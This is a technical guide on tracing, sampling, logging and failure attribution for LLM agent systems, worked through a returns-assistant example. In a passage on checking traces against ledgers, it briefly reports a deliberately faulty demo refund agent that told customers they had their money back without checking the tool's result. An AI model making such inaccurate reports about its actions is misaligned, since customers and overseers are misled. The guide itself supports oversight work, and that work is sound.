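Mishra and Sharad prove the general point. Let *E* be the recorded events, *D* the delegations, and *R ⊆ D × E* the relation that says which delegation each event belongs to. If no recorded field depends on *R*, two different versions of *R* can produce the same record, so nobody can recover *R* from the record alone. Their first example does not work, because both of its groupings put the same events together, but the proof does not need it. The result follows almost directly from its assumption. In practice, this means someone has to record the delegation when the action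 happens.

The simplest remedy is to add a delegation ID to every span, but Mishra and Sharad argue that the record also needs to connect each new delegation to the original one. Without that link, when an agent passes part of its task to a sub-agent, a search for everything done under the original permission will miss the sub-agent's work. They propose putting a gateway between the agents and the tools to create the IDs and tie each one to an authenticated person or service, because otherwise a compromised agent could label its actions with somebody else's ID. If the ID is missing, the gateway marks the event as "unbound" so that an investigator can tell missing data from an action that nobody delegated.

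They tested the idea partly on simulated data. The median delegation covered 35 causally separate groups of events in one workflow, 55 in another and one in the third. They designed the workflows to create difficult cases, so these numbers do not show how common the problem is in real companies. Their gateway also cannot record actions that bypass it.

### How a trace breaks

An orphan span has a parent ID that matches no stored span. This often happens because programs normally send a span only when it ends, so if the assistant crashes halfway through, the finished child spans arrive without their parent. The viewer may show them as separate trees or leave them out. A configuration problem can look similar. Anthropic warns that Claude Code does not pass its OpenTelemetry export settings to the shell commands and MCP servers it starts, so a program run this way may have the right trace ID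 but nowhere to send its spans.

If a component does not receive a trace ID, it usually starts a new one, and one request becomes two traces. Cloudflare's gateway does this when a call arrives without its two trace headers, which are separate from `traceparent`. The first trace then has an unexplained gap, and the second has a root span such as `chat` where the shop would expect `handle_request`. Counting root spans by name is a quick way to find such breaks. An invalid ID, which can come from copied sample code, can have the same effect. The trace ID in Cloudflare's own example is not valid hexadecimal because it contains letters beyond f in the alphabet.

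Streaming can leave a trace incomplete. Many assistants display a reply as the model generates it, and the function that starts the stream returns before most of the text exists. If the instrumentation closes the span at that moment, the trace contains a very short, successful model call with no reply, no stop reason and no output tokens. The same fields can be missing if the customer closes the page before the stream ends.

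Retries don't show up in a trace when a library automatically repeats a failed call and a single span covers all the attempts. Three attempts then appear as one long span, usually with the token count of the last attempt, so the model looks slow. Engineers often discover the other two attempts from the records of a gateway or tool server, which show three requests. Giving each attempt its own span under a common parent avoids the problem.

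### Checking that the traces are complete

Some gaps leave no sign in the traces. A program with no instrumentation, for example, produces no orphan spans or strange roots, so a team can find it only by comparing the spans with another system's records.

For model calls, the vendor's billing data is a good choice. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a usage and cost service, in beta since October 29, 2026, that reports tokens by model, API key and user. Anthropic's Compliance API is unsuitable on the Claude Platform because, according to @IT's *「シャドーClaude」対策が可能に Anthropicが「Compliance API」公開* (2026), it does not log interactions with models there. For tools, the tool server's log or the payment company's list of refunds can serve the same purpose.

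The team should choose a period that ended long enough ago for late spans to arrive, and count before it drops any traces on purpose. If both the application and the gateway record each model call, only one set of spans should go into the total. Tokens are safer to compare than money, since the cost in a span is often an estimate. If the shop had added its refund tool, the results for one day might look like this:

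| | In the spans | In the other record |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, tokens | 6.0 million | 6.0 million (vendor) |
| Large model, tokens | 1.2 million | 2.0 million (vendor) |
| Refunds | 41 | 43 (payment company) |

The spans cover all of the small model's usage but only 60% of the large model's. The engineer should first look for a program that calls only the large model, perhaps an uninstrumented reporting script. If the gateway's total is also 1.2 million, the script is probably bypassing the gateway, and comparing the spans with the gateway alone would have shown no discrepancy.

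The engineer should match refunds to spans by individual ID, because a missing span and a duplicate span would cancel out in the totals. A refund without a span could come from a hidden retry or an employee using another program. If a span has no matching refund, the request may never have reached the payment company.

Sequence numbers can also help detect missing events. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* lists a session ID and a sequence number among the fields that Claude Code sends with each event. If a session's numbers jump from 14 to 16, an event is probably missing. Such gaps can reveal events lost in transmission, but not actions that the program never recorded.

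The contents of the two records are worth comparing, as well as the counts. Snowflake built a demonstration with three refund agents, two of them deliberately faulty. One asked for a refund of the whole order when the customer wanted less, and the other didn't check the tool's result before telling customers they had their money back. All three looked healthy in their traces. The faults appeared only when Snowflake used a shared run ID to match each trace with the refund ledger, which listed the amounts paid.

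## Which traces and how much text to keep

The shop can match traces with its refund ledger only for requests whose traces it still has. Operators of busy systems often discard most traces to save money, and many never store the text of prompts and answers. The shop has to decide what to keep before the customer complains, and either of these choices could leave it without the evidence it needs about the laptop question.

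### How much data agents leave behind

In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured how much data eight agent frameworks left on disk after answering questions about ten documents totaling 600 KB. One framework stored nothing, and the others left between 0.32 MB (CrewAI) and 5.10 MB (LangGraph) per task. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of a trace because they include checkpoints, saved states that let an agent resume after a crash. In a working supply-chain system, the median task left 715 KB, but a tenth of tasks left 81 MB or more.

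Much of this data is repeated. LangGraph's database stored each byte of content almost 13 times on average. If a framework saves the whole history again at every step, and each step adds the same amount, the total after *T* steps is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + *T*, or *T*(*T* + 1)/2, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the storage. In one stress test, an agent that read the same 2 KB file 200 times left 323 MB of stored data. When Yu and colleagues stored each distinct piece of content only once, the data shrank by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and they could still reconstruct everything their tests checked.

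Spans without text are cheap by comparison. Cloudflare offered tracing free during its beta and scheduled charges to begin on October 1, 2026. Paying customers of its hosting platform would then get 20 million spans a month and pay $0.60 for each further million. If the shop's assistant answered 1,000,000 requests a day with eight spans each, it would produce 240 million spans in 30 days, at a cost of about $132. Cloudflare keeps the spans for only seven days.

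### Head sampling

Sampling means keeping only some of the traces. In head sampling, the tracing system chooses whether to keep a trace when the request starts, usually at random and at a fixed rate such as 5%. This is simple and efficient, but the choice can't depend on how the request turns out.

All the components need to make the same choice, or the trace will have holes. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specification solves this by using the trace ID as a shared source of chance. The last 14 digits of the ID form a random number *R* between 0 and 2⁵⁶. For a sampling probability *p*, each component calculates a threshold *T* and keeps its span if *R* is at least as large:

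*T = (1 − p) × 2⁵⁶*

The trace ID in the `traceparent` example ends in `c07e92d45b8f13`, which is slightly more than 75% of the way through the range. At a 1% sampling rate, the threshold is 99% of the way through, so every component would drop that trace. At 25%, the threshold is 75% of the way through, so every component would keep it.

Components can also use different rates, but the lowest one limits the number of complete traces. In an example from OpenTelemetry, a website's front end records every request, a storage service records one in 10 and a cache records one in 1,000, so only one trace in 1,000 is complete.

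Suppose 500 of the shop's million daily requests fail. Head sampling at 1% keeps about 10,000 traces a day, about 5 of them failures. On roughly nine days in ten, the number of failures kept will be between 2 and 8. That may be enough to notice a common fault. But if expired policies cause only 20 of the 500 failures, the chance of keeping even one example on a given day is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If a customer complains about a particular request, the chance that the shop kept its trace is 1%.

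According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a sample of 1% or less often represents a busy system very accurately. This is true of common behaviour, such as the typical response time, but if 500 requests fail, a 1% sample keeps about five of them, and an engineer can learn little from those about the other 495. The same page advises teams to consider sampling at 1,000 traces per second or more, and suggests that systems with tens of small traces per second may not need it. A million requests a day is about 12 per second. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends not sampling language-model or agent calls at all. The shop therefore has little reason to drop spans, unless each one contains a lot of text.

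### Tail sampling and silent failures

Tail sampling waits until the request ends, then uses the whole trace to decide whether to keep it. A typical set of rules keeps every trace that contains an error, every slow one and a small random share of the rest. The rules can also use attributes, for example to keep more traces from a newly deployed component. The sampler has to hold all the spans until it decides, and OpenTelemetry warns that this can take dozens or even hundreds of machines in a large system.

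These rules would not single out the laptop question, which took less than two seconds and produced no error. Suppose that 10,000 of the shop's daily requests are slow or contain an error, and that 100 of the 500 failures are among them. The other 400 failures are silent. On average, the shop would keep:

| Rule | Traces | Loud failures | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 4 |
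| Errors and slow requests only | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Errors, slow requests and 1% of the rest | 19,900 | 100 | 4 |

The third rule keeps about 20 times as many failures as head sampling, but it doesn't keep more of the silent ones. An engineer who read all 104 failures it keeps would probably conclude that nearly every failure involves an error or a delay, although four in five of all failures involve neither.

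More sophisticated samplers examine the contents of spans. *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace with a normal status and normal timing whose log contains an error message about a faulty configuration. Most tail samplers would discard it. The Gleaner sampler turns each trace into a set of event pairs, such as "span started, then this log message", and favours traces with warnings, errors or unusual pairs. In tests on 161 injected faults, root-cause analysis tools were 42% to 107% more accurate with Gleaner's 1% sample than with the next-best sampler's. They also did better with this sample than with all the data, presumably because it contained fewer routine traces. Gleaner takes 0.74 milliseconds per trace, or about 12 minutes per million traces.

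However, Gleaner was built for conventional web services. The laptop trace contains no warning or unusual event, and a correct answer to a similar question would produce the same pairs. In *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025) suggest recording more detail once monitoring detects an anomaly, but this would miss the laptop trace for the same reason.

A rule could keep every trace in which a document's `valid_until` date has passed, but the shop would have to anticipate that kind of failure. Complaints are a more general signal, but they usually arrive after the sampler has decided, as the delays of up to 60 days in Wu's study suggest. For silent failures, it is probably safest to move unselected traces to cheap storage for a few months, an option that OpenTelemetry also mentions. If even that costs too much, the shop could select individual spans instead of whole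 traces, as *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes. For example, it could keep the retriever's span for every request and drop the router's.

### Estimating rates from a sample

A biased sample can still give an unbiased failure rate if the shop knows the probability with which it kept each trace. It counts each kept trace as 1/*p* requests, a weight that OpenTelemetry calls the adjusted count. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if request *i* failed and 0 if it did not. The estimated number of failures is a sum over the kept traces:

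*N = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ*

A failed request has a probability *pᵢ* of entering the sum and adds 1/*pᵢ* when it does, so on average it adds 1. Under the third rule in the table, the 100 loud failures count once each and the 4 silent ones count 100 times each. The total is 500, of which 80% are silent, as in the full data. Without the weights, silent failures would appear to be 4% of the total. Omitting the weights can also distort comparisons between groups of requests.

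An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With 1% head sampling, the standard error of the daily estimate is √(500 × 0.99/0.01), or about 222, so an estimate of 300 or 700 would not be surprising. Over 30 days, the standard error falls to about 8% of the total. The shop also needs a person or another model to decide which of the kept traces are silent failures. Each correct answer wrongly marked as a failure adds 100 to the estimate.

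OpenTelemetry stores the threshold with each span so that later tools can calculate the weight. A stage that selects spans with an unknown probability must erase the threshold, because a wrong weight would distort the totals.

Weighting does not work for traces that had zero probability of being kept. Under the second rule in the table, the estimate would be 100 failures a day however many silent failures there were. Weighting also cannot recover the laptop customer's trace or reveal a type of failure that the sample missed. A trace with a weight of 100 represents 100 requests in a count, but the other 99 may have failed for different reasons.

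### How much text to store

OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for making text opt-in: storage costs, legal requirements, and the need to give different people access to operating data and to customers' data. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, added that sending large amounts of text could slow the application down. A company has four main options:

| Text capture | What the shop would store | What an investigation could lose |
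|---|---|---|
| Off | Timings, model names, token counts | What the model read and wrote |
| Redacted | Text without personal details | Errors in the details removed |
| By reference | A pointer on the span, with the text elsewhere | The text, if the other store deletes it first |
| Full | All the text on the spans | Anything past the tool's size limit |

Turning off text capture makes it harder to identify the responsible component, but the shop could still record document identifiers and expiry dates. For the laptop question, these would show that the retriever returned an expired policy, but not that the model followed it, since the current policy was also in the results.

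Redaction software replaces names, addresses and similar details with placeholders. If it replaces every order number with `[ORDER]`, an engineer can no longer see that the customer wrote 5521 and the assistant looked up 5512. A consistent placeholder for each number, such as `[ORDER_A]` and `[ORDER_B]`, would preserve the difference without revealing either number. Dates are harder to redact because an engineer needs the purchase date to check a returns decision.

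OpenTelemetry recommends storage by reference for production systems with a lot of data or sensitive text. The shop can then let most engineers see the spans but only a few see the conversations. It can also store each policy once, under an identifier calculated from its exact text, and point to it from thousands of traces. This would save space and preserve the wording the model saw, even if someone later edited the policy. OpenTelemetry has not yet defined a standard format for the pointers, so a new trace viewer may not be able to follow them.

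Sampling does not necessarily reduce the amount of text stored this way. OpenTelemetry recommends running the upload function whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so a team that keeps 1% of its traces could still store the text of every conversation. The same function can redact the text before uploading it.

Full capture is the most convenient option for debugging and the riskiest for privacy. OpenTelemetry considers it best suited to cases such as testing before launch. Even full capture can omit text. Cloudflare warns that it may cut off long messages and tool results, and that its traces are not a complete record of a conversation. If Cloudflare cut off the end of the laptop prompt, the current returns policy could be missing from the trace, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the retriever had never found it.

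### What current tools store by default

Defaults differ even between tools on one platform. Cloudflare's tracing supports several ways of building agents:

| Tool | Messages | Tool arguments and results |
|---|---|---|
| Think | Off | Off |
| `wrapAISDK()` | Off | Off |
| Flue | On | On |

A team that moved from Think to Flue without changing the settings would start storing its customers' conversations. Teams should also check for copies outside the tracing system, which turning off text in the traces would not remove. Six of the eight frameworks that Yu and colleagues tested kept a complete conversation history on disk when set up to save sessions as their documentation describes.

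### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or perform safety functions in products such as medical devices. A returns assistant would normally fall outside this category. The main rule, *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

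Under the EU AI Act, the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Article 19 for providers, artificialintelligenceact.eu; Article 26 for users, European Commission). Cloudflare keeps traces for only seven days, so a company covered by this rule would have to export them.

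These duties do not apply yet. An amendment signed on July 8, 2026, and published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for systems covered by product-safety laws. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if it doesn't. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep any data it needs to check compliance.

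Article 12 does not specify whether a company may sample its logs or must store the text of prompts. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, a company that kept 1% of its traces might struggle to show that it could identify risks, especially rare ones. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even complete records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what. This goes beyond the wording of Article 12, but a trace of an automated hiring decision would be of limited use if it did not show whether anyone had reviewed the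 decision.

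## Finding the errors in a single trace

If the shop kept the laptop customer's trace and its text, an engineer could read all eight spans in a few minutes. Many traces are far longer, but checking only the final answer can miss errors. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares language models that judged agents' runs by the outcome alone with models that read each step. The outcome judge caught 34% of the runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool, and the step-reading judges caught all of them. An engineer who reads a trace from the top may still miss an early mistake because it looks harmless. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step and shows no sign of it until it falls into an infinite loop.

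### A reading procedure

It usually helps to start with the answer and work backwards:

1. Before opening the trace, write down the right answer and where it comes from. The source should lie outside the trace, since a fluent explanation from the agent is easy to accept.
2. List the claims in the answer that the customer received, and search backwards for the earliest span that contains each one.
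3. Compare each component's input with its output. If the output follows from a bad input, look for the error further back.
4. Mark every error, and for each one quote both the mistake and the text it contradicts.
5. Check whether a later step corrected the error or whether it reached the answer.

Searching backwards through a trace is quick, but it can't find omissions, because a query the agent never ran leaves no text. Comparing inputs with outputs can reveal them.

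The rule about quoting two passages comes from *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), whose system discards any suspected error unless it can cite both passages. An engineer who can't find the contradicted text may have found a step that is unusual but not wrong.

### Reading the laptop trace

The right answer is yes, under the shop's 30-day policy, but the assistant said no and cited a 14-day limit. A search for that limit leads back to the input of the second model call, and from there to `pol_0117`, the retriever's first passage. The engineer then compares inputs with outputs:

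| Component | Input | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | The question | Small model | None visible |
| First model call | The question | Requests for the policy and the order date | None |
| Retriever | "time limit for returning a laptop" | Old policy, warranty page, current policy | Returned an expired policy |
| Order tool | The customer's order | Correct date | None |
| Second model call | The date and all three passages | "No", based on 14 days | Ignored the 30-day policy |
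| Guard model | The reply | Allowed it | None in what it checks |

For the retriever, the two pieces of evidence are the policy's expiry date and the date of the question. For the second model call, they are the reply and the 30-day policy in the call's input. The assistant never sent the expiry dates to the model, so the model may have been unable to tell which policy was current, but it could have pointed out the conflict or searched again. An engineer who compared the reply only with the first passage would miss this error, because the reply follows from that passage.

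The trace doesn't show whether the large model would have noticed the conflict, so it's unclear whether the router chose wrongly. The guard model worked as intended, but the shop has no component that compares replies with its policies. A missing component has no span, so the engineer should note this gap separately.

Both errors affected the answer, unlike an error the agent corrects before answering. Suppose the model had first looked up order 5512, gotten a result with another customer's name, and then looked up the right order, 5521. That mistake would not explain the wrong answer, but it would still be worth recording because the agent might not correct it next time.

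### Recovered and surviving errors

Long traces often contain many errors that did not matter. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs from two public collections. They found 381, more than seven per run. In each run, they classed the earliest error responsible for the failure as critical. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 62%, and 31% persisted to the end. The remaining 7% were never repaired but had no effect. For example, one agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the number.

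Their system sorts errors by asking whether the agent corrected the mistake and whether it left a mark on the outcome:

| | Left a mark | Left no mark |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Costly resolution | Clean resolution |
| Not corrected | Manifest active | Latent active |

An error counts as corrected only if a later step returns to the same point and contains text that replaces the mistake. The "costly" category covers corrections that took more than half of the run. An agent that spends most of its turns on a wrong approach may run out of turns before it finishes, so an error it fixed can still help explain the failure. Both errors in the laptop trace are "manifest active". Choosing which surviving error caused a failure is a separate problem.

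The number of errors in a trace depends on the task. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) reports an average of 2.0 errors per trace in customer-service conversations and 6.2 in deep research, where agents gather evidence from many web pages. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 1,890 of 2,790 research runs contained at least one error. When a trace has several errors, an engineer who stops at the first has a good chance of picking one that did no harm.

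### Lists of error types

A taxonomy, or list of error types, gives the reader a checklist and lets a team count similar errors across traces. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, divide about 20 types into three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Invented facts or tool results, poor retrieval, misread tool output, wrong tool, bad formatting, ignored instructions |
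| Execution | Wrong tool definitions, missing access keys, rate limits, service errors, timeouts |
| Planning and coordination | Lost context, needless repeated calls, drifting from the goal, badly organised subtasks |

In the laptop trace, the retriever's error is poor retrieval, and the second model call's error is closest to misread tool output. TRAIL groups both under reasoning, but fixing the first means removing expired documents from the index. The group name therefore doesn't reliably identify which component needs fixing.

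MAST (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in systems where several agents work together. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), it was derived from 200 traces of such systems. Deshpande and colleagues note that MAST covers only reasoning and coordination. TRAIL also has a group for execution errors, such as a tool rejecting an access key. A team whose agents hand work to one another might use MAST to classify handover errors and TRAIL to classify tool errors.

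Execution faults seem to be fairly rare in the traces researchers have studied. *From Anomalies to Failures* attributes only 1% of 391 errors to the environment. The largest groups were errors in planning (20%) and in combining evidence (18%). Deshpande and colleagues also found few execution errors, but warn that these can be the hardest to recover from.

### How people labelled TRAIL

TRAIL is also a collection of 148 labelled traces that researchers use to test automated readers. The traces contain 1,987 OpenTelemetry spans, recorded with the OpenInference conventions. In 117 of the traces, a team of agents answers research questions from the GAIA benchmark. In the other 31, a single agent tries to fix software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark.

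Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through the model and tool spans in order. For each error they recorded the span, the type, the evidence, a description and the impact (low, medium or high). They found 841 errors in 575 spans. One of the paper's tables adds up to 149 traces and 835 errors, so these totals may be slightly off.

Labelling took 30 minutes for a research trace and 40 for a coding trace, and four rounds of checking brought the total to almost two hours per trace. In a sample of 63 traces, reviewers changed the labels on about 5% of spans. Deshpande and colleagues consider this high agreement, but the 5% is a share of all spans, and fewer than a third of those contain an error. If most of the changes were to the spans with errors, reviewers may have disagreed with nearly a fifth of the error labels.

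Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 42% of the total. This share may not be typical, because Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra rules, such as limits on the length of its output, partly to provoke errors.

The annotators did not check any information outside the traces. Under that rule, someone labelling the laptop trace could mark the old policy as an error only because the trace records its expiry date.

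Madvil and colleagues found other flaws in the labels. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span in two steps and to the model's span in the next two, though the cause was the same. Some error types also overlap. In another trace, a model skipped a planned search and made up an answer, and the annotators labelled this as both drifting from the goal and ignoring instructions. An automated reader can therefore lose points for a reasonable diagnosis.

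### How automated readers score

In May 2025, Deshpande and colleagues gave each trace to eight language models and asked them to list the errors. The strictest measure, joint accuracy, counts an error as found only if the model names both the right span and the right type. Let *A* be the set of span–type pairs that the annotators marked in a trace, and *P* the set that the model reported. As Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe the scoring, the result for one trace is:

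*joint accuracy = |A ∩ P| / |A|*

The final score is the average over all traces. If the annotators marked five errors in a trace and the model reported 20, of which four match, the model scores 80% on that trace. False alarms do not lower the score, so an engineer cannot assume that most of the errors a high-scoring model reports are real.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the coding traces, which Deshpande and colleagues summarise as 11% overall. Length was a major obstacle. The coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process that set. Scores also tended to fall as traces got longer.

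Newer models alone have not solved the problem. In October 2026, Sanayei and colleagues ran TRAIL's original method with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it scored 22% on the research traces and 4% on the coding traces. Changing how the model reads the trace has produced larger gains.

AgentCompass, from the company FutureAGI, converts the spans into a numbered outline. A model then plans its checks, such as which spans to inspect for tool errors, and carries them out. The system also stores error patterns from earlier traces and adds relevant ones to the prompt. Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025) report 23.9% on research and 5.1% on coding in *AgentCompass*. They tested only the complete system, with their own fine-tuned model, so it is unclear which part helped. They also reviewed the system's apparent false alarms and judged many to be real errors that the annotators had missed. In one trace, an agent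 ignored the same kind of error message for ten consecutive steps, and the annotators had marked only the bad formatting.

Madvil and colleagues, who work for the evaluation company Deepchecks, have a model judge each span separately. It scores model calls on reasoning and instruction-following, and tool calls on whether they achieved their purpose. Other checks cover the whole run, because some errors are visible only across several spans. In one run, an agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video and eventually made them up. The span checks found the invented figures and a badly formatted tool call, but only the checks on the whole run found the poor retrieval and the repeated useless calls.

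This method reached 61.6% on research and 63.8% on coding with GPT-5.4, which scored 14.6% and 1.4% when it read each trace all at once. However, Madvil and colleagues define joint accuracy as the share of reported errors that match a label, so they divide by |*P*| instead of |*A*|. This would change the score in the earlier example from 80% to 20%, so their results are hard to compare with the others. Reading span by span probably helps, since the same model scored much higher with it, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

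*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that models settle too early on a plausible explanation. Its method, Continual Search, asks the model three more times to challenge its diagnosis and look for evidence it has not yet read. Across all 148 traces, this raised GPT-5.5's joint accuracy from 14.3% to 20.7%. Asking the model only to reconsider raised it to 17.0%, so about half of the gain came from the instruction to search. Continual Search raised Claude Opus 4.8's score only from 13.3% to 15.2%.

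On a set of short traces, with a median length of 2,400 tokens, the extra rounds lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 51.6% to 43.7%. The model had probably read each trace in full the first time, so further questions only pushed it to change correct answers. For a trace as short as the laptop customer's, one careful reading will probably work better than four.

Sanayei and colleagues' system, Sauron, applies a rule similar to Qi and colleagues' requirement for quotations. One model searches the trace and proposes claims, each with the location of its evidence. The system then retrieves the evidence from that location. It checks simple claims, such as the order of two events, mechanically, and checks the rest with a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited text. The system must base its verdict on claims that pass these checks.

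With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron reached 44% on research and 10% on coding, about twice the scores of TRAIL's original method with the same model. It also cost about twice as much, at $841 for the full set. In a separate test on personal-assistant tasks, removing Sauron's check on claims lowered its accuracy only slightly, while removing its access to the trace lowered it a lot, so much of its advantage may come from searching the trace well.

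| Method | Date | Research traces | Coding traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once | May 2025 | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| AgentCompass | September 2025 | 23.9% | 5.1% |
| Span-by-span judging (different definition) | May 2026 | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| Continual Search with GPT-5.5 | September 2026 | 20.7% for both sets together | |
| Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026 | 44% | 10% |

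Sauron's scores are not fully comparable with the older ones either. TRAIL can record one interaction as several spans, and Sanayei and colleagues converted the reported locations to a common form before scoring.

Sauron scored low on coding traces partly because it often located an error but gave it a different name. It found 43% of the spans that contained errors but matched only 10% of the span–type pairs. An engineer could still use its reports to decide where to start reading. For now, automated readers are better at suggesting where to look than at listing every error.

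### Tools for reading by hand

Sauron can search the trace for a phrase, open one event with its neighbours, list all the calls to a tool, check which of two events came first, and display the span tree. These searches are also useful to a person. In the personal-assistant test, giving the model the whole trace instead of these searches improved accuracy very slightly and tripled the cost.

Searching is less reliable for showing that something did not happen. If an engineer searches for "refund" and finds nothing, the agent may still have promised the customer their money back without using that word. If the trace recorded every tool call, the list of calls can show that the agent never called the refund tool, but someone has to read all of the agent's messages to establish that it never promised a refund.

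AGDebugger, described in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), lets a developer both read and change a run by a team of agents. A message viewer shows what the agents sent one another and lets the developer pause them and send a new message to one agent or all of them. The developer can also return to an earlier point in the conversation, edit a message and let the agents continue from there. An overview chart helps the developer navigate a long history.

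With a similar tool, the shop's engineer could go back to the retriever's result, delete the old policy and see whether the assistant then said yes. This simple form of replay needs care if the agents can act outside the conversation, because going back to an earlier message does not return money that a refund tool has already sent.

Huo and colleagues point out that developers who inspect traces rarely turn what they find into automated tests. The laptop trace could be turned into two such tests. One would fail if an expired document reached the model. The other would give the model two conflicting return policies and fail if it chose one without mentioning the conflict.

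## Deciding which component is responsible for a failure

Failure attribution means naming the component and the step responsible for a failed run. In the laptop trace, the retriever and the second model call both made errors that reached the answer. If different teams maintain them, each team has some reason to blame the other. Which one is responsible depends on how the shop defines responsibility, and it isn't obvious that a single component has to be.

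### Two definitions

Most research on failure attribution uses the definition in Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. A mistake is a decisive error if correcting it, and nothing else, would have turned the failed run into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one is responsible. Let *Rₜ* be the run that would have followed if the component acting at step *t* had acted correctly. The responsible step *d* is then:

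*d = min { t : step t is a mistake and Rₜ succeeds }*

The steps after *t* don't stay as they were in the original run. They continue from the corrected state.

Without the condition that step *t* is a mistake, the definition could blame the router for a reasonable choice. The router acts before the retriever, and sending the question to a larger model might also have produced the right answer, because that model might have noticed that the two policies conflicted. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a mistake before applying the definition.

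Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They blame the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

*d = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }*

Chen and colleagues also take each component's duties into account. If a later component has the job of checking an earlier one's work, they consider the run recoverable until the checker misses the mistake. In their example, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should catch such errors lets it through, so they blame the verifier. Under Who&When's definition, the agent would normally be responsible, because its error came first and correcting it would also have saved the run.

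Failure is rarely "inevitable" in the literal sense, because a language model's output is partly random and a later step nearly always has some small chance of correcting the error. In practice, annotators have to judge whether the system had a realistic chance of recovering.

### Who is to blame for the laptop answer?

Both errors in the laptop trace are decisive. If the retriever had returned only the current policy and the warranty page, the model would almost certainly have answered yes. It would also have answered yes if the second model call had applied the 30-day policy. Under Who&When's definition, the retriever is responsible because its error came first.

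Under TraceElephant's definition, the retriever is not responsible, because the current policy was in the model's prompt and the model could still have answered correctly. The second model call is responsible, because its refusal made failure inevitable, given that the guard model wasn't meant to catch it. If the guard had been meant to check the dates of source documents, it could still have stopped the reply, and it would be responsible instead.

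| Definition | Responsible component | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Retriever | Remove expired documents from the index |
| Failure becomes inevitable | Second model call | Give the model the dates and tell it to report conflicts |
| Failure becomes inevitable, and the guard should check dates | Guard model | Find out why the guard missed the old date |

The last two rows could have identical spans. They differ only in what the shop expects the guard to do, which may be recorded in a design document but not in the trace.

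Who&When's definition tends to point to where an error entered the system, and TraceElephant's to the last missed chance to stop it. For the shop, the retriever is probably the better component to fix first, because the expired policy could mislead any model that reads it. But all the repairs in the table are worth considering, so an engineer should record every decisive error, not only the one the chosen definition selects.

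### Failures that fit neither definition well

The wrong answer about the laptop needed both errors, so correcting either one is enough to prevent it. Other failures can't be fixed by correcting a single error. Suppose the order tool had also returned the wrong order, for a laptop bought 40 days ago. If someone corrected only the policy, the assistant would still refuse, because 40 days is more than 30. If someone corrected only the order, it would refuse because 20 days is more than 14. The run therefore has no decisive error under Who&When's definition, even though it contains several serious mistakes.

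*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to such cases by blaming the step whose correction reduces the failure the most. To measure partial failure, the method has a language model simulate the corrected run and then measures how close the new answer is in meaning to the right one. With two errors like the shop's, correcting either one alone would still lead to a refusal, so the measure would do little to distinguish them.

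Agents can also fail by giving up. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied simulated customer-service agents that often handed the customer over to a human with the job unfinished. The goal was still within reach at that point, so no step had made failure inevitable. They checked 596 failed runs of one agent by replay and found that only 66 (11%) contained a step that put the goal out of reach. The share was about 2% for retail tasks and 36% for airline tasks. For the rest, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, a convention that replay had not confirmed.

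### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their 126 logs average 9 steps. The other 58 logs come from a hand-built system and average 29 steps. Each log is labeled with the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step.

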